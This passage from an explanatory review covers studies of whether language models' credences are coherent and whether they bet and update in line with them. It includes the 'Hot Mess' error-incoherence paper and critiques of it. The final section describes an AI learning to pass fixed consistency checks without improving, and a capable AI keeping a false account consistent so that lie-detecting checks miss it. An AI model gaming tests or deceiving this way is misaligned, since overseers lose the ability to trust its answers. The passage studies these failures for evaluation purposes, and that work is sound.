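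**Iterated expectation.** The third test compares credences only with other credences. Suppose an AI doesn't know a patient's age and gives her a 0.3 chance of heart disease. It thinks she is equally likely to be over 60 or not, and would give her a 0.5 chance if she were over 60 and 0.2 otherwise. Those two average to 0.35, not 0.3, so the AI's credences are incoherent. The gap is 0.05, a sixth of its original credence.

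Language models typically had much larger gaps than a standard statistical model trained on the real frequencies. No language model was consistently the best, not even GPT-5 with high reasoning, which had done very well on monotonicity. Obeying the probability axioms and acting on one's stated credences therefore seem to be separate skills, though this evidence comes from only four models. This makes some sense, because an AI can choose sensibly in light of each credence it states even if its credences together violate the axioms.

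Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated credence changed when they told the model that they would score it differently. For most models the change was about as large as the variation between repeated answers to the same question, but for Llama it was about twice as large. The paper cites a 2022 experiment in which more than half of the human participants failed a comparable test.

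### Models that bet against their own forecasts

A few months earlier, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had tested decisions differently, by having seven models bet, in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They first measured each model's credence on a Metaculus question. Then they showed it a market price and told it how much money it had and what to maximize.

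Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in an event, and a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 40 cents. If the model is told to maximize its expected winnings, it should spend all its money on tickets. If it is told to maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth, which penalizes large losses more heavily, it should spend a third of its money. In both cases it should bet on the event. By stating the goal, the researchers avoided having to infer it, provided that the model adopted the goal it was given.

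The models often bet against their own stated credences. None bet in line with them more than 79 per cent of the time under any method, and several, including the GPT models, did so less than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bets for their credences than not betting at all would have been. Most of the models could bet correctly on a simple coin toss, so they could do the arithmetic.

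Trusting the market doesn't fully explain why a model would bet against its own forecast. The researchers told the models that the market was fair, and a model that believed this might drop its own forecast and adopt the market price. But it would then have no reason to bet on either side.

The same study tested how models revise their credences. Each model estimated a patient's risk of diabetes from a random selection of her measurements, then saw the rest and estimated it again. It also estimated how likely the new measurements would be if she did or didn't have diabetes. Bayes' rule combines those likelihoods with the first risk estimate to give what the second should be. The typical gap between that figure and the model's actual second estimate ranged from about 24 percentage points for the small Llama 3.1 model to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o was less accurate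 on its second estimate than on its first.

These gaps may be partly due to how Pal and colleagues measured credence. The models often refused to state a probability of diabetes, so they used the probability that a model would answer "T" rather than "F". Training that rewards right answers can make such probabilities overconfident.

Pal and colleagues also found that better-calibrated models were more consistent in revising their credences, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Whether they were more consistent in betting depended on how the researchers measured credence.

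| How closely models bet in line with their credences | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Credence from output probabilities, expected winnings | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Credence from output probabilities, logarithmic goal | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| Stated credence, expected winnings | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Stated credence, logarithmic goal | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The negative correlations mean that the better-calibrated models agreed less with their own credences when they bet. This is surprising, but the evidence is weak, because with only seven models a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 in magnitude to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The table does suggest that a good calibration score is a poor guide to whether an AI will act on its credences.

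### Whether more capable models are more coherent

If Yudkowsky is right about optimization, these failures should become rarer as AI improves, and some have. GPT-4 had far fewer strong violations than GPT-3.5 on three of the four forecasting checks, but did only slightly better on the fourth, Bayes' rule. Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions before rating a board cut its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

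Other results are less encouraging. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. (Their threshold was stricter than the one for GPT-4, so the two models' rates aren't comparable.) More reasoning helped GPT-5 on most of Yamin and colleagues' tests, but on the crying task the gap in its decisions was larger with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning. In Pal and colleagues' test of Bayes' rule, the smallest model followed the rule most closely. None of these experiments includes a model newer than GPT-5, so we can't tell from them how the systems of 2026 would do.

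In Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 comparison, one group of people ranked entities by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings are only opinions. A smarter entity may have aims that are harder for people to follow, and it will then look less coherent than it is, as with the AI that knows about the burglars.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured incoherence instead of relying on opinions about it. They gave a model the same task repeatedly, at least 30 times in most experiments, and divided its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They defined error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

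The table shows three imaginary models that give a credence in the same true claim on many occasions. It uses squared error, one of several versions the researchers tried.

| Answers | Total error | From bias | From variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 half the time, 0.9 half the time | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 31% |
| 0.8 half the time, 1 half the time | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

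The most accurate model here is also the most "incoherent", because the measure depends on the kind of errors that remain, not on how many there are.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more variable, though about as accurate.

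Larger Qwen3 models were less error-incoherent than small ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as error-incoherent as the small ones or more so, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts and giving the models a larger reasoning budget each reduced error-incoherence. The researchers concluded that the failures of future AIs may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

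Error-incoherence doesn't measure whether an AI is vulnerable to a Dutch book. An AI that always gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A has an error-incoherence of zero, yet a bookmaker can take its money every time. An AI whose answers vary between conversations may still have coherent credences within each one. In practice, though, an AI with variable answers is likely to fail coherence checks that ask it related questions separately.

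The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the researchers moved between their technical definition and the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and that they would now call the property "cross-sample error-consistency". The reply also noted that the paper hadn't studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within a single attempt all point the same way. Consistency within an attempt seems closer to what people fear from an AI with a wrong goal, since such an AI could pursue one goal steadily in one conversation and another in the next.

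Other critics question what the results mean even under the technical definition. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of the experiments would have come out the same way for reasons unrelated to the models, so they can't support the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about long reasoning but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy. If so, we can't tell which kind is increasing when the total rises with longer reasoning.

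### What passing a test is worth

If a check's assumptions hold, a failure shows that something is wrong, but a pass shows much less. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no failures doesn't mean there are none, and their search for chess positions that fail the checks shows how much random testing can miss.

An agent can also pass these tests without having good beliefs or making sensible choices. Yamin and colleagues describe one that picks its diagnoses at random and states random probabilities. Its decisions carry no information about who is ill, so it passes the test of conditional independence. An AI that believed burglars work through a town's streets in alphabetical order could pass every check on its credences if it worked out the consequences of this belief correctly.

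Passing will mean even less if developers train AIs on the checks. Paleka and colleagues note that an AI could learn to satisfy a fixed set of checks without becoming a better forecaster, as their own program did. They suggest having a second AI invent new checks that the first is likely to fail. This would make it harder to pass by learning particular tricks and might push the AI towards a consistent picture of the world, though that picture could still be wrong.

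Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks might also help catch an AI that lies, since they assume it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. Police interviewers rely on the same idea when they question a suspect repeatedly about the same evening. This works because people forget what they said and can't foresee every question. A capable AI may be better at remembering its answers and anticipating questions. If it settles on one false account of an event and bases each answer on it, its answers will be as consistent as true ones.
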